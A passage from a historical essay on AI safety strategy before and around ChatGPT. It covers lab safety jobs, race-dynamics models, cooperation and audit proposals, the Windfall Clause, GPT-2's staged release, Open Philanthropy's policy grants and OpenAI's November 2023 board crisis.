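Critics of these jobs worry that people gradually adopt their employer's outlook. Salary and shares push in this direction, as does spending every day with colleagues who think building AGI is a good idea. Some of what lab researchers said at the time could support this worry. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he didn't much like the term "AI safety", because it implied that other AI research was unsafe, "which is not true". Amodei told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI down, and that if anything his work might speed it up a little.

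These remarks don't show that working at the labs changed anyone's views. Amodei had already worked at Baidu and Google, and people who thought AI research was dangerous in itself were unlikely to apply to OpenAI. We would need to know what researchers believed before they arrived, and nobody seems to have collected this systematically.

The founding of Anthropic is evidence both for and against the idea that safety researchers absorbed their employers' views. A group of OpenAI employees left to start a competitor, which they would not have done if they had simply absorbed the company's views. But they kept one of OpenAI's most consequential beliefs, that people who care about safety need to build the most advanced systems themselves. They may have held it because it is right, or because they had spent years at a company where everyone's work depended on it.

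The main defence of the safety jobs, that outsiders could not have done the work, is doubtful for the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that the human comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A good university group could have afforded that, although it might not have had the idea or the expertise.

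The case for doing this research inside a company is much stronger for InstructGPT. Outsiders had neither GPT-3's parameters nor a supply of real customer requests. When the team trained GPT-3 on two public collections of academic tasks instead, it did far worse than InstructGPT. The test used requests from OpenAI's own customers, which favoured InstructGPT, but those customers were the people actually using such models. Five years earlier, a university could have done this kind of research, but by then it needed a company's cooperation.

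This defence covers people who went to do research. It is weaker for those who went to influence decisions, because arguments won in meetings are rarely published, and their results are as hard to see from outside as Karnofsky's on the board. 80,000 Hours continued to recommend some jobs at the labs, but by 2023 its review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, warned of "a risk of doing substantial harm in some cases". It revised the advice in May 2024, because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about working for these companies. Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, summed up the new position as "it's complicated".

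## Proposals for safety cooperation between AI companies, 2013 to 2022

Safety researchers could make their own lab more careful, but a lab that slowed down for safety might lose to one that didn't. In the decade before ChatGPT, people in the AI risk community, some of them employed by the labs, looked for solutions to this problem. They began with a mathematical model of race dynamics, then proposed audits, a contract for sharing extreme profits, and common rules on releasing models. OpenAI tried a few of these ideas.

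### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and some number µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Taking precautions therefore makes a team's AI safer but makes the team less likely to win.

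Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is small, teams can gain a lot by taking more risk.

The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. This is plausible because AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

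If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when each team's safety level s is µ/(e × n). If this exceeds 1, every team chooses total safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity (e) = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose total safety and the risk falls to zero.

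The risk is higher when teams know their own capabilities, because weak teams then take bigger risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. Suppose their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win only by choosing one below 0.3, which gives it less than a 0.3 chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, to the runner-up, so it has no reason to try. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader takes more risk when the runner-up is close.

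Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity makes every case safer. Extra teams make every case in the table more dangerous, but they can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

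Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams in their model are always safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own. They wrote that the danger grows the more teams know. That is a little too strong, since at an enmity of 0.5 two teams are safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own.

"Racing to the Precipice" suggested lowering enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's assist clause follows the same logic, since a company willing to help a careful rival win presumably doesn't see that rival's victory as a disaster. The paper also mentioned agreements to move away from the equilibrium, but the teams in its model choose once and cannot make promises, so the model is little help in judging how well such agreements would hold.

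Later models let companies react to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The companies race when the danger is low and slow down together when it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects of the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same pattern in a simpler game where a company is either always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe play was the only stable outcome when the maximum risk of disaster was below about 52%, and safe play was the only one above about 92%.

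Newer work differs from the 2013 result on the effect of information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that joint slowing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The likely reason is that companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are doing so, whereas rivals without an agreement benefit from not knowing each other's capabilities.

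### What a cheat gains

The two-team case can also show why a promise to be careful is hard to keep. Suppose A and B, with µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, both promise total safety. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If A secretly cuts its safety to 0.81, its chance of winning rises to 67%. These are the expected payoffs:

| | B keeps its promise | B cuts safety to 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
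| **A keeps its promise** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.33, B 0.54 |
| **A cuts safety to 0.81** | A 0.54, B 0.33 | A 0.41, B 0.41 |

Companies A and B each do better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep their promises than if both cheat. If they go on undercutting each other, they end up at a safety level of 0.5 with a payoff of 0.25 each.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, analysed this kind of problem for real companies. They asked why drug companies, which also want to be first to market, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive. These pressures seemed weaker in AI because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, even its developers may not know,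 and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

They used "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies could do this and still compete on everything else, which matters because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. A company must trust that others will cooperate, expect a large gain if everyone does, and expect a heavy loss if nobody does. It must also lose little by cooperating when others don't, and gain little by cheating when others cooperate. Under the paper's rule, company A should cooperate if that gives it a higher expected payoff than not cooperating, given how likely it thinks company B is to cooperate.

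With the numbers in the table, no value of p is high enough. Now suppose a cheat loses 0.06 in fines or lost customers. A should then cooperate if

p × 0.50 + (1 − p) × 0.33 > p × 0.48 + (1 − p) × 0.35

which is true when p is above one half. So a modest penalty is enough if A thinks that B is more likely than not to keep its word. But if only one cheat in four is caught, the penalty has to be four times as large to have the same effect.

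Askell and colleagues cited self-regulation in other industries as evidence that companies can solve such problems. American nuclear operators have an institute that inspects their plants, and people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with the government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. If so, the example is weaker evidence that companies can solve these problems without governments.

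They proposed four strategies for AI companies:

- correct mistaken beliefs, for example that safety risks can be ignored or that companies' interests conflict more than they do
- work together on shared research problems, such as testing methods and defences against misuse
- open more of AI development to outside scrutiny
- reward high safety standards and penalise low ones

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) proposed four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, greater openness, and incentives to meet safety standards. Only the incentives directly change what a company would lose by cheating on safety. The suggested incentives ranged from praise and criticism to fines and early access to new computing hardware, but governments, customers or suppliers control most of them. On openness, the paper recommended that companies reveal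 a little at a time and wait for others to do the same, so that none gains much by cheating at any one step.

They acknowledged limits to their analysis. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, or cut safety without meaning to, so there may be no "bright line" for others to respond to. If progress is very fast, there may be no later chance to punish a company that cheats. On the other hand, being first may bring less advantage than people assume, which would make the pressure to cut safety weaker from the start.

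### Making promises checkable

Penalties for cheating work only if someone notices the cheating. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) addressed this problem, following a workshop in April 2019. The report had 59 authors, from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks, among others. More than 80 AI organisations had published principles by then, but outsiders often had difficulty telling whether a company followed its own. One question the report aimed to help answer was how a developer could verify that its competitors weren't cutting corners to get ahead.

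For cooperation between rivals, the most important of its ten recommendations was auditing by outsiders. An independent auditor would get secure access to confidential information and check the developer's claims about safety, security or privacy. Competitors could then rely on the auditor's findings without seeing one another's secrets. Auditing might also avoid the problem Armstrong and colleagues had found with information, because rivals would learn how careful a company was without learning how far ahead it was. In practice, these two kinds of information are hard to separate, since testing a model for dangerous abilities also reveals how capable it is.

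In 2020 there were no established methods for auditing AI systems, and nobody had agreed to pay for audits. The report therefore recommended only that a coalition set up a task force to look into how to run and fund them. One funding idea was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the required level of safety and private organisations compete to provide the oversight.

Other recommendations would produce different kinds of evidence. Companies could run red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and share their methods. They could pay outsiders who report safety problems or bias, as software companies already do for security bugs. Developers of safety-critical systems could keep audit trails, records that investigators could use after an accident to reconstruct what happened. Labs could also measure exactly how much computing power a project used, which is much easier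 to check than a claim that the project was done carefully.

Sharing reports of failures posed the same incentive problem as the race. A company that admitted a failure would get bad publicity, while everyone else could learn from it without that harm. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's name. This would probably encourage more companies to report, but it would help people learn from failures more than it would deter failures, because a careless company would keep its good reputation.

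These proposals dealt mostly with detecting broken promises and much less with what should happen afterward. A company that refused an audit would lose some trust and perhaps some customers. The report acknowledged that verification alone was insufficient, and that governments and standards bodies were needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### The Windfall Clause

Dafoe suggested in 2018 that people would agree more readily to share a prize while nobody knew who would win it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which Dafoe co-wrote, proposed a contract based on this idea. A company would commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donation rate would rise with profits, as in a progressive income tax, but profits would be measured relative to the size of the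 world economy.

Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion a year (both in 2010 dollars):

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

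The company would donate $488.12 billion a year, a little under 10% of its profits. The expected cost of signing is far lower, because almost no company will ever earn that much. Assuming that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching such profits, and discounting future payments at 10% a year, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost at about $650 million. The same assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion if the payments start in 2060, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. They compared their $650 million estimate with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year.

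"The Windfall Clause" also argued that a contract in which an AI company promised to donate part of any extremely large profits would probably be legal in the United States, where courts judge a corporate decision by what directors could reasonably expect when they made it. Facebook, for example, gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them. The options were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, and a promise to donate an unlikely fortune could be reasonable in the same way.

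The Windfall Clause was mainly meant to reduce unemployment and inequality, but it also bears on the race. If the winner has to share its profits, losing is less bad, which in the 2013 model means lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analysed the clause within that model. In reality the effect on enmity may be weak, because the money would go to humanity at large and a rival's shareholders would gain no more than anyone else, though its staff might care more about where the money went.

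This was the easiest of the proposals to enforce. Companies already report their profits, and a signatory that refused to pay would be breaking a contract, whereas a company that ignores its principles usually is not. But a signatory might hide profits through accounting tricks, and it would owe the largest sums only once it had become one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that the clause alone could deal with a company determined to flout it. They listed staying competitive with non-signatories among their design goals, because a company that never signed would have more money to invest than a competitor that had to pay. They thought the clause would be easier to get than a drastic tax reform, because it needed the agreement of companies instead of political majorities.

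### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released smaller versions first, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the release of the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

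The delay was meant to give researchers time to study the risks of each version before the next came out. OpenAI gave four research institutions early access for this research under legal agreements, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Cornell University studied how easily the model's text fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied ways to detect machine-written text.

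OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion, mostly by people with little technical skill, but no clear evidence that they were sharing malicious code. It couldn't observe states or sophisticated criminals, though, and it knew that several governments had experimented with similar models. The lack of visible misuse could mean that staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

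Some other developers were cautious too. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their model, Grover, in stages and discussed its risks with OpenAI. Hugging Face held back some internal models. Salesforce published a large model with an analysis of its social effects. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

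Two researchers connected with Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 anyway, partly to show that it could be done. They faced no penalty, since OpenAI had no agreement with them and no way to stop them. Withholding a model delays misuse only until someone else publishes an equivalent, and by November others had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

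Verifying what OpenAI had released was much easier than finding out what other labs were about to release. Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI was "largely unable" to find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got, and that before announcing the model it had not known how soon other labs might publish something similar. They recommended better communication channels between labs and a system that vets partners once for several models, which would make it easier to share models with researchers. OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI on publication norms, which the Partnership issued in 2021.

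A developer that runs its own staged release chooses who gets to examine the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed giving this choice to a neutral "staged release board", so that auditors would be less afraid of losing access if they published something unflattering.

Staged release did not become a reliable practice across the industry. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the model, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the model 12 days after the hosted version appeared. In 2024 the Partnership on AI still called limited releases "an emerging and less-explored guardrail".

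In June 2020 OpenAI itself moved to a different method, letting outside developers use its newer models, including GPT-3, through an online service without giving them the models. This let it watch for misuse and cut off offenders, and OpenAI later wrote that the misuse it saw often took different forms from those it had feared most. The method also suited a company that wanted paying customers. Staged release of GPT-2 had lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers who wanted the model, but little revenue, so it did not test whether a company would hold back a product.

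### The joint practices of 2022

On 2 June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, three of the companies then selling access to language models, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*. They recommended that providers ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce the ban with measures like content filters, limits on use and approval of applications before launch. They also recommended that providers test their models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, disclose what they learn about misuse, and treat the people who review models' outputs with respect.

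Outsiders could check some of this, such as whether a company had published rules for users, but they could not easily check how well it enforced the rules or how thoroughly it had tested a model. The text provided for no audits, reporting to the other companies or penalties, so a company that ignored it risked only embarrassment. Careful sellers also had commercial reasons to follow it anyway. It did not call for delaying a model, limiting its capabilities or consulting competitors before a release.

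Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did not sign the joint recommendations, but they supplied supportive quotations, which OpenAI printed below the text. Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, welcomed the recommendations as a first step and wrote that more voices from academia, industry and civil society were needed. The three companies had invited others to join and expected to revise the recommendations as they learned more. Less than six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The recommendations did not require it to notify the other two companies.

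## How effort was divided between companies and governments, 2015 to 2022

Before ChatGPT, the AI risk community's main funder, Open Philanthropy, made its largest AI grant to a think tank in Washington, but the community asked governments to do very little. People looking back on those years often say the community chose companies over governments. That description fits what it asked of governments better than it fits Open Philanthropy's grants.

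### Where the money went

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises officials on security and new technology, starting with AI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Georgetown's announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, both give this amount. Two more grants followed in 2021. The table lists these grants alongside the OpenAI grant and the funding for a fellowship that placed people in policy jobs.

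| Recipient | Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 years |
| CSET, founding grant | January 2019 | $55 million | 5 years |
| CSET, general support | January 2021 | $8 million | top-up to the founding grant |
| CSET, general support | August 2021 | $38.9 million | 3 years |
| Technology Policy Fellowship | January 2022 | $2.9 million | one cohort |

Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $102 million in three grants, more than three times what it gave OpenAI. Campos and Schiff put its total grants on extreme AI risk at $330 million by 2023. If that figure covers its whole AI programme, CSET received nearly a third of the money and OpenAI about a tenth.

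The timing fits the usual account better. In late 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, listed them all in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He estimated that 22 of the 37 grants paid almost entirely for governance work. Only four of those 22 date from before 2018, and 14 date from 2020. Nine of the 22 went to four Washington institutes: CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. So Open Philanthropy had hardly begun to pay for policy work when it took its seat on OpenAI's board, but within three years it was one of that work's major backers.

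OpenAI is the only AI developer on the list, but grants are a poor measure of the effort inside companies, which pay their own staff. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spend about $32 million a year on safety teams. The estimate multiplies guessed team sizes by typical salaries and doubles the result for overheads, and it describes the years after 2022, so it is only a rough guide to the period before. Still, it shows why a funder could support the company strategy without spending much, since labs paid the safety researchers they employed.

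Totals for the whole field are even less reliable. The same overview cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, which is less than one yearly instalment of the OpenAI grant, so it cannot include all of that money. It also mentions a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which is far larger than any other figure here. The institute did policy work, but the size of the donation is a poor guide to how much work anyone did before 2023.

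### Where the people worked

The best headcount comes from a forum post of September 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Its author went through organisations one by one, using staff pages, publications and LinkedIn, and counted only people working full-time to reduce existential risk from AI. Grouped by employer, the estimates look like this:

| Employer | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
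|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Universities | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Everyone else | 154 | 49 | 203 |
| Total | 277 | 86 | 363 |

The ranges are wide. The author thought OpenAI might have had anywhere from 5 to 50 technical safety researchers, and the last group of technical staff includes about 80 people who worked independently, were still students or were in training programmes. About a fifth of the community worked at the leading labs, and even with this uncertainty, it seems unlikely that most did.

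Technical researchers outnumbered people doing "non-technical" work by about three to one, a larger imbalance than any between companies and governments. The non-technical work covered much more than advising officials, including forecasting at the research groups Epoch and AI Impacts and work by Open Philanthropy's own staff.

Counts of people working on catastrophic risk depend heavily on definitions. At CSET, for example, the author counted 10 researchers, having judged that only about half of the centre's publications that year concerned AI governance. A reader objected that CSET "isn't focused on AI safety" and that the right number was well below 10. A funder could therefore give $102 million to a Washington think tank and add very few people to the count.

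The balance changed after ChatGPT's release. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), by the same author, estimates that from 2022 to 2025 technical staff doubled to about 600 and non-technical staff grew fivefold to about 500.

### What officials heard

Muehlhauser had no objection in principle to influencing governments. He opened his review with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a study of the danger, and the researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By Nunn's account, the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. Muehlhauser hoped to fund similar successes, though he added that he wasn't suggesting aggressive arms control for AI.

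He didn't know what to ask governments for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this doubt about the direction of an effect "sign uncertainty" and illustrated it with a $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it instead has a 40% chance of gaining 100 units, a 20% chance of losing 100 and a 40% chance of no effect, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each.

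The reasoning is sound, but Open Philanthropy applied it unevenly. When it announced the CSET grant, it warned that the centre might do harm by drawing "premature regulatory attention" to AI. Its case for the OpenAI grant two years earlier had included no such warning. Muehlhauser wrote that he had more often been unsure whether a grant would do good or harm in governance than in technical alignment research. This may be true, but the comparison does not cover general support for an AI developer.

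The policy work was mostly preparatory. Open Philanthropy did try to weaken race dynamics between states. It wanted CSET to persuade the national security world that technological superiority is not the same as security, since a country can lead in AI and still suffer accidents or stumble into a war. CSET's own goals were broader and included tracking technology in countries of interest to Washington, briefing officials and training staff for policy jobs. Muehlhauser's other examples included research on how hard it is to be sure that advanced AI systems will work as intended. Officials could use such work without believing that AI might escape human control, and Muehlhauser expected much of what he funded to concern more immediate problems.

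OpenAI took a similar approach with Congress. Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, addressed a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018, the month OpenAI published its Charter. His testimony (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*) concentrated on ethical norms, the workforce and measuring progress in AI. He asked for more funded PhD places, government competitions and a federal agency, perhaps the standards agency NIST, to track what AI can do. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995.

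Clark gave safety little space. One short section covered systems whose mistakes seem alien to their developers and might cause accidents, and in a brief later passage he called for developers around the world to learn and use safety techniques. He was more vivid about misuse, warning of fake videos of politicians and of cleaning robots that someone could convert to deliver bombs. His remedy was for researchers, companies and officials to agree on norms early, so that the country would not need "reactive regulation". He thought settled norms could become "templates" for law, but he asked for no rule that would have bound OpenAI.

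Clark told the subcommittee in 2018 that the risks of AI deserved government attention, but he left OpenAI's concern about a late race to AGI to its Charter, which he attached to his testimony. His choice is understandable, since legislators might not have taken a witness seriously if he had opened with human extinction. Still, OpenAI missed a chance to explain the race to them in person.

The fellowship came closest to putting people inside government. Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have no policy experience and offered them training and help finding a post in the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. The 2022 cohort was small and came only months before ChatGPT. Its 15 fellows worked on AI or biosecurity. Five went to government offices, including that of Senator Martin Heinrich and the Pentagon's policy office, and the other ten went to think tanks and similar groups.

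The programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported criticism of its later placements, including fears that Open Philanthropy's network would put distant dangers ahead of present harms. Horizon's director said that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Politico found that Open Philanthropy had written, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity and requiring no particular worldview. Both statements can be true, but a funder with that interest probably cared what its fellows thought.

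### Dissent before and just after ChatGPT

By 2022 some members of the community had lost patience with the friendly approach. In April a LessWrong post about a truly pessimistic "containment strategy" called for persuading the top AGI researchers to stop. Its tone was much harsher, but it still focused on persuading people at the companies. One reader replied that telling researchers they were hastening the apocalypse would backfire, because they would then dismiss better arguments later, and that outreach should treat them as future allies. In 2016 Karnofsky had also worried about losing researchers' goodwill.

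In another exchange, a participant pointed out that much of the community's effort already went to governments and some to the labs, but not to the general public. The plan was partly to become the experts officials would turn to in a crisis, when governments sometimes accept drastic measures, as they had during the Covid lockdowns. The participant guessed that grassroots campaigning might make officials trust these experts less. The plan was coherent, but it depended on the crisis being visible and leaving enough time to act.

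*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, also from 2022, prompted a different complaint, that if MIRI thought alignment was almost certain to fail, it could have continued its own research and urged everyone else to try something different. The criticism has force, because almost any way of gaining time looks better when the chance of solving alignment in time is very low.

The best-known dissent was *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT's release by AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded since 2016. The essay began with people who fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity. They could try to build a safe machine first, or they could try to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. Katja Grace thought the second option obviously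 deserved consideration. She had collected objections to it over months of conversations, and AI Impacts (2022) advertised the essay as answering "18 or so reasons" for dismissing the idea out of hand. Among other things, she argued that declining to build a technology does not make someone a Luddite. She also noticed that people who were eager to make huge efforts on hard problems in alignment research gave up much sooner when the difficulty was getting people to hold back.

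Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that a slowdown could create an "overhang". Computing power would keep improving while AI development waited, so capabilities might jump when development resumed, leaving less time to notice a misaligned system. This is a serious objection to a short pause if nobody uses the time well. Whether it also rules out a longer pause depends on how much safety research could achieve in the meantime, which nobody in 2022 could measure.

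Another reader thought that safety work mainly lacked good ideas and people to carry them out, and that labs could show much more restraint without giving up their products or badly hurting their interests. If so, persuading companies could still achieve a lot. A third feared that an alliance with people who opposed AI for other reasons would make honest discussion harder. None of these objections shows that slowing AI down was impossible. One reader who disagreed with Grace's conclusion still recommended her essay for its arguments.

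### A bet, and a circle of acquaintances

The community's caution about regulation was deliberate. Karnofsky defended it in 2016, Open Philanthropy repeated it when it funded CSET, and Muehlhauser expressed it in numbers in 2020. Nobody seems to have deliberately decided to favour companies over governments in general. Muehlhauser wrote that spending on governance varied greatly from year to year, depending on how much time his staff had and which opportunities arose.

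Those opportunities often came through people the funders already knew, as the OpenAI grant had. Open Philanthropy's support for CSET also depended on trust in its founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left. The field had a few hundred people, and some of them worked on both the company strategy and the policy strategy. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst on CSET's founding team, joined OpenAI's board in 2021.

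The division of effort also depended on who was willing to listen. Muehlhauser observed that few people working on AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI, because most found it too speculative or too far off to plan for. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were already discussing it, so a funder looking for people who took the subject seriously would have found many of them at the labs, even without deciding to prefer companies.

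The Washington work produced few demands, even though by 2020 Open Philanthropy could pay for think tanks and, through CSET, had respected people who could get a hearing in national security circles. Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that there was no concrete list of goals for this work yet, because his team's expectations were still changing as it learned more.

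## OpenAI's board as a check on the company

By 2023 two directors with ties to the AI risk community sat on OpenAI's board, which gave the community a stronger position there than at any other leading developer except Anthropic. That November they helped dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned five days later and they left the board. The episode is the best test so far of whether directors who put safety first can restrain a company that needs investors.

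### A charity in charge of a company

In 2019 OpenAI concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money but would remain under the control of the non-profit board. The company's first duty was to OpenAI's Charter. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own everything above that. This capped Microsoft's return on its $1 billion investment at $100 billion. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, Microsoft got no seat on the non-profit board.

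OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold stakes in the company at any time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

These rules did not cover the staff, whom OpenAI wanted to offer something like start-up shares. Employees who would have to carry out an unprofitable decision therefore stood to lose money from it. The rules also did not address what would happen if OpenAI came to depend on one investor for computing power, as it soon did on Microsoft.

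In March 2019 the board had eight members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other five were Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Helen Toner joined the same year.

Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had joined later, all left during 2023, and nobody replaced them. The board then had three insiders and three outsiders. Removing Altman took four votes, so the outsiders needed one of the other two insiders.

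### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did.

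Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

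Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he agreed to an independent investigation. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in 2024.

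### Conflicting accounts of the reason

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 it published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board, which also added three new directors.

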